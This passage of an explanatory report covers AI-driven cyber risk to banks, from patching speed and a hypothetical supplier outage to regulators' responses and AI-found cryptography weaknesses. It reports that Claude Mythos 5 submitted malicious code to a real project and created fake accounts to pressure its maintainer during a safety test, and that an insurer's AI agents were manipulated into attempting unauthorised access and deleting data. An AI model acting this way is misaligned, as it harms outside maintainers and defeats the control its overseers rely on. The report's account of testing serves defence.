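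Attackers were already getting faster before Mythos. Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, found that the average time from a patch's release to attackers exploiting the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. These averages cover only the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which are a minority of all flaws. No comparable figure has turned up for the months since Mythos, so it is unclear how much further the interval has shrunk.

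On the older averages, the bank in the example had lost its safety margin by 2023, and a further fall in the interval from five days to one would add only four days of exposure. That suggests AI's largest effect may be on the number of flaws and attackers, with the shorter interval making an existing problem somewhat worse. Some flaws have no safe interval, because an attacker finds them before the supplier does.

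Scale is how much work one attacker can do. A criminal group with three good programmers can study a few targets at a time, but with capable AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps on their own), it can study hundreds. Banks have more work even if nobody attacks them, because each flaw that defenders find means another patch to install. Martin reported an observable increase in patches and relayed a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations would run greater operational risks if they failed to keep up with them.

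AI can make smaller firms worth attacking by lowering the cost of an attack. Suppose a small pension administrator would pay a €500,000 ransom, and an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding. The expected gain is €10,000. If the attack requires €30,000 of a specialist's time, a profit-seeking criminal will leave the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to €2,000, attacking 100 such firms costs €200,000 and brings in an expected €1 million. The firms' defences are no worse than before, but their size no longer protects them. This matters to banks because some of those small firms are their suppliers.

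A bank can respond by patching faster, but updates can cause outages too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at banks. A bank that cut its patching time from 25 days to three by skipping tests would reduce the risk of an attack but increase the risk of an outage from a faulty update. It would do better to automate the tests, keep its inventory current, and separate its systems so that an attacker who gets into one can't easily reach the rest.

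### What defenders gain

AI can help with most of that work, and defenders have some lasting advantages. They can examine their own source code, which outsiders often can't see. They can also run a model on a program before release to find flaws before they reach customers. Once everyone has installed a patch, attackers can no longer use that flaw and have to keep finding new ones.

British authorities have encouraged firms to use AI in this way. In a joint statement in May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said firms should consider automated and AI-enabled defences that "operate at comparable speed to AI-driven attacks". They also wanted firms to be able to recover quickly from disruption.

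There is some evidence that the tools work. The FCA asked firms about their experience and published the results on 2 September. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), firms were getting better at finding and analysing cyber problems as the models advanced. They got the most from a model when they paid attention to its "harness", meaning the environment, controls and processes around it that make its output useful and safe. The FCA added no new rules or expectations.

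This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the firms were describing their own experience, and a bank that finds more flaws does not necessarily suffer fewer break-ins. An AI model may find 500 flaws in a week, but the bank still has to decide which ones matter, test the repairs and install them without interrupting payments. If an old program's supplier has gone out of business, there may be nobody to write the patch.

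Defenders may well have the advantage in the long run, since they can remove flaws permanently, but the next few years look worse for them. Attackers can use a new model the day they get it, while a large bank has decades of old software to fix. Restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders only months of extra time, because open-weight models are not far behind. Their developers publish the trained model itself, so anyone can run it privately and strip out its safeguards.

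### One supplier's outage, hour by hour

A successful attack on one bank mostly harms that bank. In November 2023, ransomware hit the US brokerage arm of ICBC, a Chinese bank, and left it temporarily owing $9 billion to the bank that settled its trades. ICBC put money into the brokerage, and the wider market for US government bonds kept working. An attack becomes systemic, meaning that it threatens the whole financial system, only if the damage spreads faster than firms and authorities can contain it.

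A software company runs the systems that four medium-sized banks use to send large payments. At 6.30 in the morning, its staff find malicious code in those systems. They can't tell which banks the attackers have reached, so they disconnect all four. The backup site runs the same software and may also contain the malicious code.

When markets open at 8.00, the four banks can still receive money into their accounts at the central bank, but they can't send any. On a normal day they would have received £8 billion by noon and sent about the same amount. Today they receive the £8 billion and send nothing, so the rest of the banking system is £8 billion short.

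Another bank, which has never dealt with the software company, was expecting £1 billion of that money. It has £400 million in spare cash and must pay £900 million by 1 p.m. to a clearing house, which collects deposits to cover possible losses. It is £500 million short. It would usually borrow the difference from other banks for a few hours, but they are also waiting for payments and would rather keep their cash. Some begin to delay their own payments until money comes in, so the delays now reach banks that have no connection with the supplier or its four customers.

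The clearing house has to decide whether to declare the bank in default for missing the deadline. If it does, it will have to close out the bank's trades, which could push prices down for everyone. If it waits, it is trusting that the bank is short of cash only because of the outage. It will probably wait, because the cause is publicly known. The decision would be harder if the bank had been in trouble the day before.

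In the afternoon, some lenders can't renew their loans to investment funds that borrow against government bonds, so the funds sell bonds to raise cash. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England warned that in a severe stress, heavily indebted investors cutting their positions could amplify market moves and pass the strain back to the banks that lend to them. That warning wasn't about cyberattacks, but an outage when bond markets were already unsettled could set off the same sales.

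Meanwhile, house purchases have fallen through and employees at some companies haven't received their wages. The four banks' customers can't tell whether their money is safe. A fifth bank uses a different supplier, but its customers don't know that, and some move their savings as a precaution, which they can do from their phones in a couple of minutes. A solvent bank with working computers can still lose deposits because people think it might be next.

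The authorities have good tools for part of this problem. The central bank can keep its payment system open late and lend the £500 million against government bonds, which solves the cash shortage for that bank and any others in the same position. It can also say publicly which banks are affected. But it can't restore the software company's systems or tell which of the payment orders waiting at the four banks are genuine. The banks' corporate customers can't easily send large payments through another bank, as British regulators found in their 2024 stress test.

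The length of the outage therefore matters most. If the software company restores service by 3 p.m., the four banks can send most of their payments before the day ends, and the outage is costly but minor. If attackers have altered the payment records, the banks may have to check two or three days of orders against their customers' files while new orders pile up.

AI makes outages at several suppliers at once more likely. Attackers could find a flaw in a component that many companies use, or attack more companies in the same week. A central bank can lend to 20 banks almost as easily as to one, but the specialists who clean infected systems are scarce, so a second and third outage could last much longer than the first.

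### Bailey's letter to the G20

Bailey addressed this danger in his letter, which the FSB published on 31 August. He wanted financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as Martin quoted him.

Press reports went slightly further than the FSB on how Bailey ranked the risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, reported that he had put AI's effect on cyberattacks above every other stability concern. The FSB's press release used the phrase "most immediate concern" right after introducing frontier AI models, so the phrase most naturally means that cyber risk is the most immediate of the dangers AI poses. The release also described at some length the risks from a disorderly fall in markets, fragile government debt, private credit and growing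 leverage (investment with borrowed money), and it did not rank AI above them.

The FSB put the AI warning at the top of its release, which is unusual for a technology risk. But "immediate" describes how soon something may happen, and is little guide to how much damage it would do compared with a collapse in bond markets.

Bailey asked governments to take, as a priority, "appropriate steps to support safe and responsible model release and deployment". According to the FSB's shorter summary, these steps should work globally. He asked financial firms to make sure that they could respond to and recover from an attack, and that their critical third parties and other common suppliers were resilient. The FSB's summaries include no separate request to AI developers, but government action on model release would affect them.

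The request to governments is new, whereas regulators had been telling banks to improve their recovery plans for a decade. It implies that Bailey didn't expect banks' defences to be enough alone. It is also vague, because "appropriate steps" could mean outside testing before a release, limits on who may use a model, or early access for defenders. Different steps would suit different countries. A government without a leading AI company might care most about access, which was the complaint in April.

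Events that summer had lent some support to the request. Martin noted that advanced models had taken unauthorised action against outside systems during security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. In a test at the institute in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), said no harm had resulted. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the case is better evidence of what such a model can do than of how it normally behaves. For banks, it means that an attack through a supplier's software may start with a badly contained test as well as with a criminal.

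### The FSB's October reports

Six weeks later Bailey wrote to the G20 again. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reproduced the FSB's announcement of 12 October, which listed volatile government bond markets, private credit and AI among the risks. The letter introduced several reports that the US presidency of the G20 had requested. The reports on AI adoption and on modernising regulation and supervision are relevant to Moloney's later complaint that regulators lack the right tools.

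The AI report contains the 12 voluntary practices that the FSB published on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them. Four apply to the whole firm, such as deciding who is accountable for AI and adding its risks to existing risk management. The other eight cover the life of an AI system, from choosing a model to human oversight of its work. One of these is to deal with AI-specific cyber threats through testing, information-sharing and security controls. Another covers dependence on outside AI providers, including what happens if many firms rely on the same few and how a firm would carry on if its provider failed.

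The report describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found this before customers were affected, which supports the FSB's recommendation to test. The case also shows that a bank installing AI to save money can give attackers a new way in.

The practices are mostly about AI that financial firms choose to use. A bank could follow all 12 and still take 25 days to install a patch. The FSB published the draft in June. Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank, who leads the FSB's AI workstream, said at the time that the practices were designed to help institutions adopt AI responsibly while the technology changed rapidly, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*. The law firm Linklaters presented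 the draft against the background of concern over Mythos, so some readers may have taken it for the FSB's answer to AI-driven attacks.

The FSB collected comments until 22 July, and the final version has more on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. It remains guidance that firms can adapt to their size and risks. The FSB plans to update it as the technology changes and to keep safe AI adoption on its agenda in 2027.

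The modernisation report is a consultation, so its content may still change. According to RTP's *Conselho de Estabilidade Financeira propõe modernizar supervisão dos bancos* (2026), the FSB proposed eight principles for modernising bank supervision after some countries complained that capital and liquidity requirements were holding back growth. Liquidity requirements make banks keep enough cash, or assets they can quickly sell, to survive a run of withdrawals. The FSB said in its announcement that the principles would help members make their regulation and supervision more effective, efficient, risk-focused and forward-looking.

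Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve had described the project in a speech, *Modernizing financial regulation*. The project's aims included supporting growth and responsible innovation, and using more data and technology in supervision. Better data would help with AI-driven attacks. In 2025 the FSB had found that none of the authorities it surveyed collected monitoring data on firms' AI use more than once a year. Supervisors would learn far more from weekly data on which banks had failed to install an urgent patch than from an annual questionnaire.

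The growth aim could have the opposite effect. A government that wants lighter rules might cut inspections and reporting duties, including some that would reveal weak cyber defences. It might also move supervisors from low-value paperwork to these newer risks, which would be an improvement. High-level principles allow both, so the effect on banks' security will depend on how each country applies them.

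### Britain's November plans

British authorities went into more detail on 19 November, when the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published two documents. The first is draft guidance on managing cyber risk, which clarifies how existing rules apply to cyber security and adds no new ones (Shepherd, 2026, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*). It is aimed mainly at banks, building societies and insurers, and makes cyber security a matter for their boards. The regulators also encouraged payment companies, electronic money firms and investment exchanges to follow it.

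In the second document, a set of effective practices on AI and cyber resilience, the regulators warned that firms have less time to patch flaws because AI is shortening the gap between discovery and attack. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) stresses that the practices are non-binding and separate from the consultation on the draft guidance. A bank therefore breaks no rule by ignoring them, but its supervisors might still ask why it did, especially if an attacker later used a flaw it had been slow to patch.

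Keeping the AI practices separate lets regulators revise them without another consultation. Formal guidance on patching AI-discovered flaws could be out of date before it took effect. But the firms with the weakest defences have the least reason to read voluntary advice.

In support of the warning, the FCA said firms had reported more cyber incidents to it in October 2026 than in any other month of the previous year and a half. The peak could reflect a rise in attacks, but it could also reflect a single faulty supplier or better detection and reporting by firms. The figures don't show how many attackers used AI. Katharine Braddick, who heads the PRA, said attacks were becoming "more frequent, complex and dangerous", and that regulators needed confidence that firms could contain them and recover quickly.

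A week later, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly. It cited the growing sophistication of AI agents and open-weight models since July, and recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, whether they work alone or together. It also argued that AI was making financial firms more interconnected, because they increasingly rely on the same technologies and providers. A bank that buys an AI tool to defend itself may therefore add to the shared dependence that lets an outage spread between firms.

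The Bank plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Such a test presents firms with a severe hypothetical disruption and examines how they would keep their services running. Unlike a penetration test on live systems, it can explore attacks that nobody has yet carried out. But its designers have to guess what AI will be able to do in 2027, and the leading models may have changed again by the time firms have acted on the results. The test will stay useful for longer if it focuses on how several firms would recover from losing the same supplier, because that problem is much the same whichever model the attackers use.

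The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents. In the invented outage, the clearing house needed to know whether a bank was insolvent or merely waiting for money, and the central bank needed to know which payment orders were genuine. If three such outages happened in different countries on the same day, several regulators, central banks and security agencies would have to provide those answers before the payment systems closed. An exercise can at least show which authorities would be waiting for information from others.

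## AI discoveries in cryptography and the warnings that followed

Most of the flaws that Mythos found were programmers' mistakes, which a supplier can fix with a patch. In November and early December 2026, AI companies reported another kind of weakness, in the mathematics behind encryption. If a mathematical problem turns out to be easier to solve than cryptographers believed, a patch can't fix that. Banks have to replace every encryption method that relies on the problem, which can take years.

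### How a mathematical attack differs from a quantum one

The quantum attack on RSA has been public since the 1990s, but the machine needed to run it does not yet exist. A mathematical attack may run on ordinary computers. Regulators can track progress in quantum hardware, but a mathematical discovery can come without warning, and whoever makes it can keep it secret. In Mosca's inequality, z, the time until encryption can be broken, could already be zero without a bank knowing. Damage from a mathematical attack could also spread faster, because thousands of attackers could run copies of the same program, while the quantum computer that Gidney described would break about 70 RSA keys a year.

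A discovery often weakens a method without making it practical to break. Cryptographers measure a method's strength in bits. Breaking a method with 128 bits of security takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and each lost bit halves the work. Cutting 128 bits to 100 would be a major result, but nobody could carry out 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

The replacement standards are at risk too. Cryptographers' definitions of security already allow for an attacker who uses AI, but *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) argues that AI casts doubt on whether the mathematical problems behind cryptography are as hard as everyone assumes, including lattice problems as much as factoring.

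In July, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found a flaw in HAWK, a post-quantum signature method that NIST was considering, and a better attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Each result cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Birch (2026) pointed out in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack on HAWK needed no quantum computer. For the smallest test version, it cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, which takes one server a few hours. The designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew HAWK. No bank was using it, and full AES remains unbroken.

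### Cheaper attacks on old RSA keys

In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. These keys are half the common length, and NIST stopped approving them for new signatures after 2013. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that one weakness makes signatures easier to forge and the other makes keys easier to factor. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

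*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a single forgery takes four billion queries. A query is presumably a request to the device that holds the signing key. At 1,000 requests a second, the attack would last about 46 days, so a bank that monitors or limits such requests could probably stop it.

The factoring result concerns breaking keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026). Bulk attacks can require less computation per key because some of the work is the same for every key of a given length. Antipov also reported a 3.5-fold cut in computing costs. That saving matters for 1024-bit keys, since ordinary computers factored an 896-bit number in September. It would make little difference to RSA-2048, since factoring a 2048-bit key with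 the best known method takes about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1024-bit key.

Banks may still have 1024-bit keys in old equipment and forgotten programs. A cryptographic inventory should find these keys, and banks no longer have any good reason to keep them.

### Anthropic's result on lattices

Over the last weekend of November, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported that Elon Musk had heard them "from a few people" and that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing the claim. No laboratory had publicly demonstrated such a break.

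On Monday, 30 November, Anthropic reported that its unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on some of the lattice problems behind two of the replacement standards, ML-KEM for key agreement and ML-DSA for signatures. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company said there was no real-world risk to today's security.

The attack exploits a shortcut that makes the standards efficient. ML-KEM-768 uses a 768-by-768 grid of numbers, which would take 589,824 numbers to describe if they were all unrelated. ML-KEM instead builds the grid from nine blocks, each determined by 256 numbers, so 2,304 numbers describe all of it. This design, which cryptographers call a structured lattice, saves space and time, but attackers can try to use its regular pattern to break the encryption.

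AI added to doubts that some cryptographers had held about such patterns for years. According to a June post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), no expert would now advocate basing security on ideal lattices, a simpler kind of structured lattice.

AI discovered the new attack, but it is a quantum algorithm that only a large quantum computer could run. It is important because the work it requires grows slowly with block size. Cryptographers had believed that doubling the block size would roughly double the number of bits of security. Under the new attack, that number grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the block size. The base-2 logarithm of 256 is 8 and that of 512 is 9, so doubling the block size from 256 to 512 multiplies the bits of security by only about 81/64, an increase of about 27%.

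An attack can be impractical even if the work it requires grows slowly. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed how much work the attack would take, with help from AI models. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. NIST intended those versions to be about as hard to break as 128-bit AES, and even the best earlier attacks on them are far from practical.

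The new attack would take fewer steps than the older one only for much larger blocks. If the new attack took 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps at a block size of 256, and the older one took 2¹⁴⁰, the block size would have to double five times, to 8,192, before the new attack took fewer steps. The real gap is wider, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is well below CIRG's estimate. The standards also keep the block size fixed and use more blocks in their stronger versions.

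CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but didn't know whether improvements would ever make the actual standards easier to break. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice methods using ordinary computers, and no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured methods, which banks could use instead, though they need larger keys. FrodoKEM, the best-known unstructured method for key agreement, needs a public key of more than 15,000 bytes, compared with 1,184 for ML-KEM-768 at a similar security level.

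In a footnote, CIRG mentioned separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. They follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The theoretical improvement is slight, and CIRG did not say how much computing power the attacks would need in practice.

The panel still recommended moving to the new standards. That seems right, because a bank that waits keeps using RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Still, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, had reason to call the result "a harbinger of things to come". *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) quoted him as worrying that AI might be getting very good at breaking such systems.

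### The warnings of 2 December

Two days later the NSA issued its advisory. In the accompanying press release, the agency wrote that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The agency called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat.

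The NSA addressed the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle classified information and military operations. It did not address ordinary banks. It told the operators to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, list the algorithms in each system, and find and remove any it hadn't approved. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that some of the unapproved algorithms are widely used on websites. The NSA also wanted systems that let operators change algorithms quickly.

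The agency didn't name the companies or the algorithms, or say whether it meant more than the discoveries already public, according to Sabin (2026) in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" and was surprised by it.

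On the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a calmer joint statement. They had concluded, in consultation with the companies, that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. They named financial services as one of the sectors the government would work with more closely.

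The two messages are compatible, and the NSA signed both, though Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, took them as a sign that the agencies couldn't agree. A weakness that nobody can exploit today is still urgent if replacing the method takes seven years. The wording is also consistent with a threat that is immediate but narrow, such as a very expensive attack on a few valuable keys.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued their own joint statement that day, urging organisations to move to NIST's standards as soon as possible. This call preceded Moloney's speech. NIST followed late on 3 December, saying it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old methods. The dates banks have been planning around may therefore change again within months. According to Soghoian (2026), in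 *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, NIST named no algorithms either.

### What the NSA may have been told

The most detailed attempt to work out the secret came from Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language. The NSA had told operators to look in particular for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the two large ones it approves, and its examples did not include RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he inferred that 256-bit curves, the most common kind, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He considered RSA and P-384 possible stopgaps and saw no new concern about ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

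He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would not be a significant threat without major progress in quantum hardware, and the agencies had mentioned no such progress.

Both inferences are plausible but uncertain. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, pointed out that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm in each family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. P-256, the common 256-bit curve, was already missing from the approved list, and the agency may just have been enforcing an old policy. As for hardware, a quantum method that needs far fewer resources would bring the danger closer even if the machines had not improved. The falling qubit estimates of 2025 and 2026 brought it closer in the same way.

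Secondhand reports also suggest weaknesses in elliptic-curve cryptography. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him the curve P-256 was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may apply it to any method that turns out to be weaker than it was designed to be, even if nobody can yet exploit the flaw.

Cook (2026), in *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, relayed a more specific rumour. Cryptographers had believed that a curve's security in bits is half its size, or 128 bits for a 256-bit curve. According to the rumour, it is only a third, or about 85 bits. A million processors, each performing ten billion steps a second, would need about a quadrillion years for 2¹²⁸ steps, but little more than a century for 2⁸⁵. If the rumour were true, criminals still couldn't break 256-bit keys today, but specialised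 chips or one more discovery might change that. P-384 would give 128 bits, which fits the NSA's approved list, but this is weak evidence because the rumour may have started with people reading that list.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, went further, saying that his company had received a briefing and advising people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He also wrote that "we're not doomed" and that there was still time. Prince may know more than the outside analysts, but his company sells security services, and its shares rose by more than 10% during the scare, Tangermann reported.

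Others thought the public was reading too much into the advisory. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly.

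Two days later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed part of what Valsorda suspected in a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these were the discoveries the government had meant, and that the discoveries were unrelated to the lattice papers. The weaknesses didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public.

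It is therefore no longer reasonable to think the NSA was reacting only to the lattice result. But nobody has publicly shown a practical break of RSA-2048 or P-256, so the experts were right on that narrower point.

| Discovery | Target | Quantum computer needed? | Known danger today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | HAWK, a candidate signature method | No | None for banks, which don't use it |
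| Google DeepMind, early November | 1024-bit RSA | No | Limited to old keys, and still costly |
| Anthropic, 30 November | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Yes | None; older attacks are cheaper, and also impractical |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, undisclosed | Some cryptography in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | Not public | Not immediate, according to the companies |

The public doesn't know which algorithms the undisclosed discoveries affect, how many bits of security those algorithms have lost, or what an attack would cost. It is also unclear who else has found the same weaknesses. The companies say the flaws have always existed, and Soghoian noted that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew.

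The companies' own plans are perhaps the best available clue to how serious the problem is. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish migrating their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and their critical systems sooner. They may be acting partly for appearances, and they have fewer old systems than a bank. But they know what the weaknesses are, and their date is at least three years before the G7 group's target for the most critical financial systems.

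### Whether to pause the research

OpenAI had begun to limit such work before the NSA spoke. On 30 November, The Information reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. The report, quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), listed factoring, discrete logarithms and lattices among the sensitive subjects. Chen feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

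The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies did not announce a pause on 5 December. They defended the research as good practice, but said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

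A day later, Reuters reported that the NSA had already shut down the laboratories' research on the subject. According to Soghoian, the NSA had also proposed rules for any work that continued, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. That is hard to reconcile with the companies' statement, unless they were defending research in general while some of their own had stopped.

The case for a pause is that nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been developed. Once a laboratory has one, it can leak through a careless employee or a break-in, and a few pages of mathematics might be enough for someone else to use it. Every month without a leak gives banks time to replace more of their old cryptographic methods.

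The case against telling the laboratories to stop is that other people can make the same discoveries. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000, which many governments and some criminal groups could afford, and American companies aren't the only ones with capable models. If the laboratories most willing to report flaws stop looking for them, defenders lose their warning while attackers keep looking. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument, which the companies cited. Soghoian said it would be unwise and futile to tell the laboratories to stop.

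The proposed first look raises a separate problem because the NSA, which protects American systems, also breaks foreign codes and may have reasons to keep a flaw secret. Soghoian wanted NIST to speak for the government instead, and independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to discuss the briefings. CIRG asked the laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent. Failed attacks would be safer to publish than successful ones and would help banks choose a replacement.

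Withholding how an attack works is easier to justify than withholding what it targets. Capable attackers have surely read the same hints as Valsorda, while banks still have to decide what to replace first. If the weakness affects only 256-bit curves, a bank could move many connections to P-384 as a stopgap while it prepares for the new standards. If it affects the larger curves too, that move would be largely wasted. Without guidance, banks may rush to change everything at once, which Soghoian warned could be costly and take important systems down.

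### How a hybrid key exchange works

Banks can use hybrid connections to protect themselves against some of this uncertainty. When a customer's phone opens one, it creates two temporary key pairs, one for the elliptic-curve method X25519 and one for ML-KEM-768. It then sends both public keys, which total 1,216 bytes.

The bank's server creates its own X25519 key pair and combines the private key with the phone's X25519 public key to calculate a first secret. It then uses the phone's ML-KEM key to wrap a second secret. The server replies with its X25519 public key and the wrapped secret, which total 1,120 bytes. The phone calculates the first secret from its own X25519 private key and the server's public key, then unwraps the second.

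Both computers now have the same two 256-bit secrets. They join the secrets end to end and put the result through a hash-based function to produce the AES key for the session. An attacker who has recorded the exchange and broken only one method still lacks 256 bits of the input, far too many to guess.

| What happens | Elliptic curve alone | ML-KEM alone | Hybrid of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantum computer runs Shor's method | Exposed | Safe | Safe |
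| AI finds a practical attack on elliptic curves | Exposed | Safe | Safe |
| AI finds an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers | Safe | Exposed | Safe, until a quantum computer exists |
| Someone finds a practical quantum attack on ML-KEM and builds the machine | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| An attacker can forge the bank's signature | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

The fourth row shows the gap that Anthropic's lattice result could one day open. A quantum computer that could break ML-KEM could also break the older elliptic-curve method, so the older method would add no protection. CIRG encouraged hybrids whose parts have different mathematical foundations. Against a quantum attacker, both parts also need to be post-quantum. One example is ML-KEM with HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes and which NIST selected as a backup in 2025.

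Hybrids have a further weakness if the rumours about 256-bit curves are right. X25519 uses one of those curves, so it would give less protection if ML-KEM has a flaw. A bank could use P-384 as the older half instead, with little extra overhead. An attacker can also store the traffic until both methods have failed. If one fails in 2030 and the other in 2038, the attacker can read the stored traffic in 2038.

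Signatures, covered in the last row of the table, can also be hybrid. The bank signs with both an old method and a new one, and the receiver accepts the message only if both signatures are valid. If the receiver accepted either one, an attacker would only need to forge the weaker. Valsorda thought that banks and others should still protect confidentiality first, because attackers can already copy data, but that replacing signatures had also become urgent.

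int08h remarked on the NSA's "newfound love" of hybrids. If the agency has indeed moved closer to its German and French counterparts, an international bank would find it easier to build one system that satisfies all three.

### Why banks should expect to move again

Before November, a bank could reasonably treat the move to post-quantum cryptography as a single long project that would eventually end. Suppose it finishes in 2033, after seven years, and in 2034 someone finds a practical attack on ML-KEM. If programmers wrote ML-KEM directly into each application, replacing it might take until 2041. In the meantime, a hybrid of ML-KEM and an older algorithm would protect the bank's new traffic from attackers with ordinary computers, but not from those with quantum computers.

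With crypto-agility, the bank could change its cryptographic method centrally and might finish most of the work in months. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that agility had become the main measure of readiness, ahead of confidence in any single algorithm. Agility helps whichever method fails, and the bank can start without knowing what the NSA is withholding.

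Equipment is the hardest part. Sabin reported an NSA warning that some devices contain cryptography that owners can't change during the device's working life. A payment terminal with ML-DSA fixed in its chip would pass a test for post-quantum readiness but might be useless if someone broke ML-DSA. Buyers should therefore ask both which algorithm a device uses and whether they can replace it later.

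CIRG also advised organisations to choose the highest security level each application can support. For key agreement, moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds only 384 bytes to the public key and 480 to the ciphertext, which would not noticeably affect most banking apps.

Kobie cited a report that only 27% of companies were on course to deploy the necessary protections in good time. Before it finishes migrating, a bank can test its agility by changing the encryption method in one live service and timing the change, including the wait for its suppliers.

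## Why watchdogs find it hard to act together

British authorities gave banks a lot of advice about encryption in the days around Moloney's speech. In late November the Bank of England stressed speed at the quantum security roundtable that Clancy reported. On Tuesday, 1 December, Katharine Braddick of the PRA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that regulators were concerned about recent cryptographic research. Regulators wanted banks and insurers to have contingency plans in case their encryption proved weak, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). On Wednesday the Bank's new Systemic Resilience Council met for the first time, and the Bank pressed lenders to move to PQC as quickly as possible.

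No letter from Braddick or statement from the Council has turned up. Reuters learned about the meeting from two people briefed on it. Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026), The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026) all draw on the Reuters story, so they don't corroborate each other.

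### More urgency, same dates

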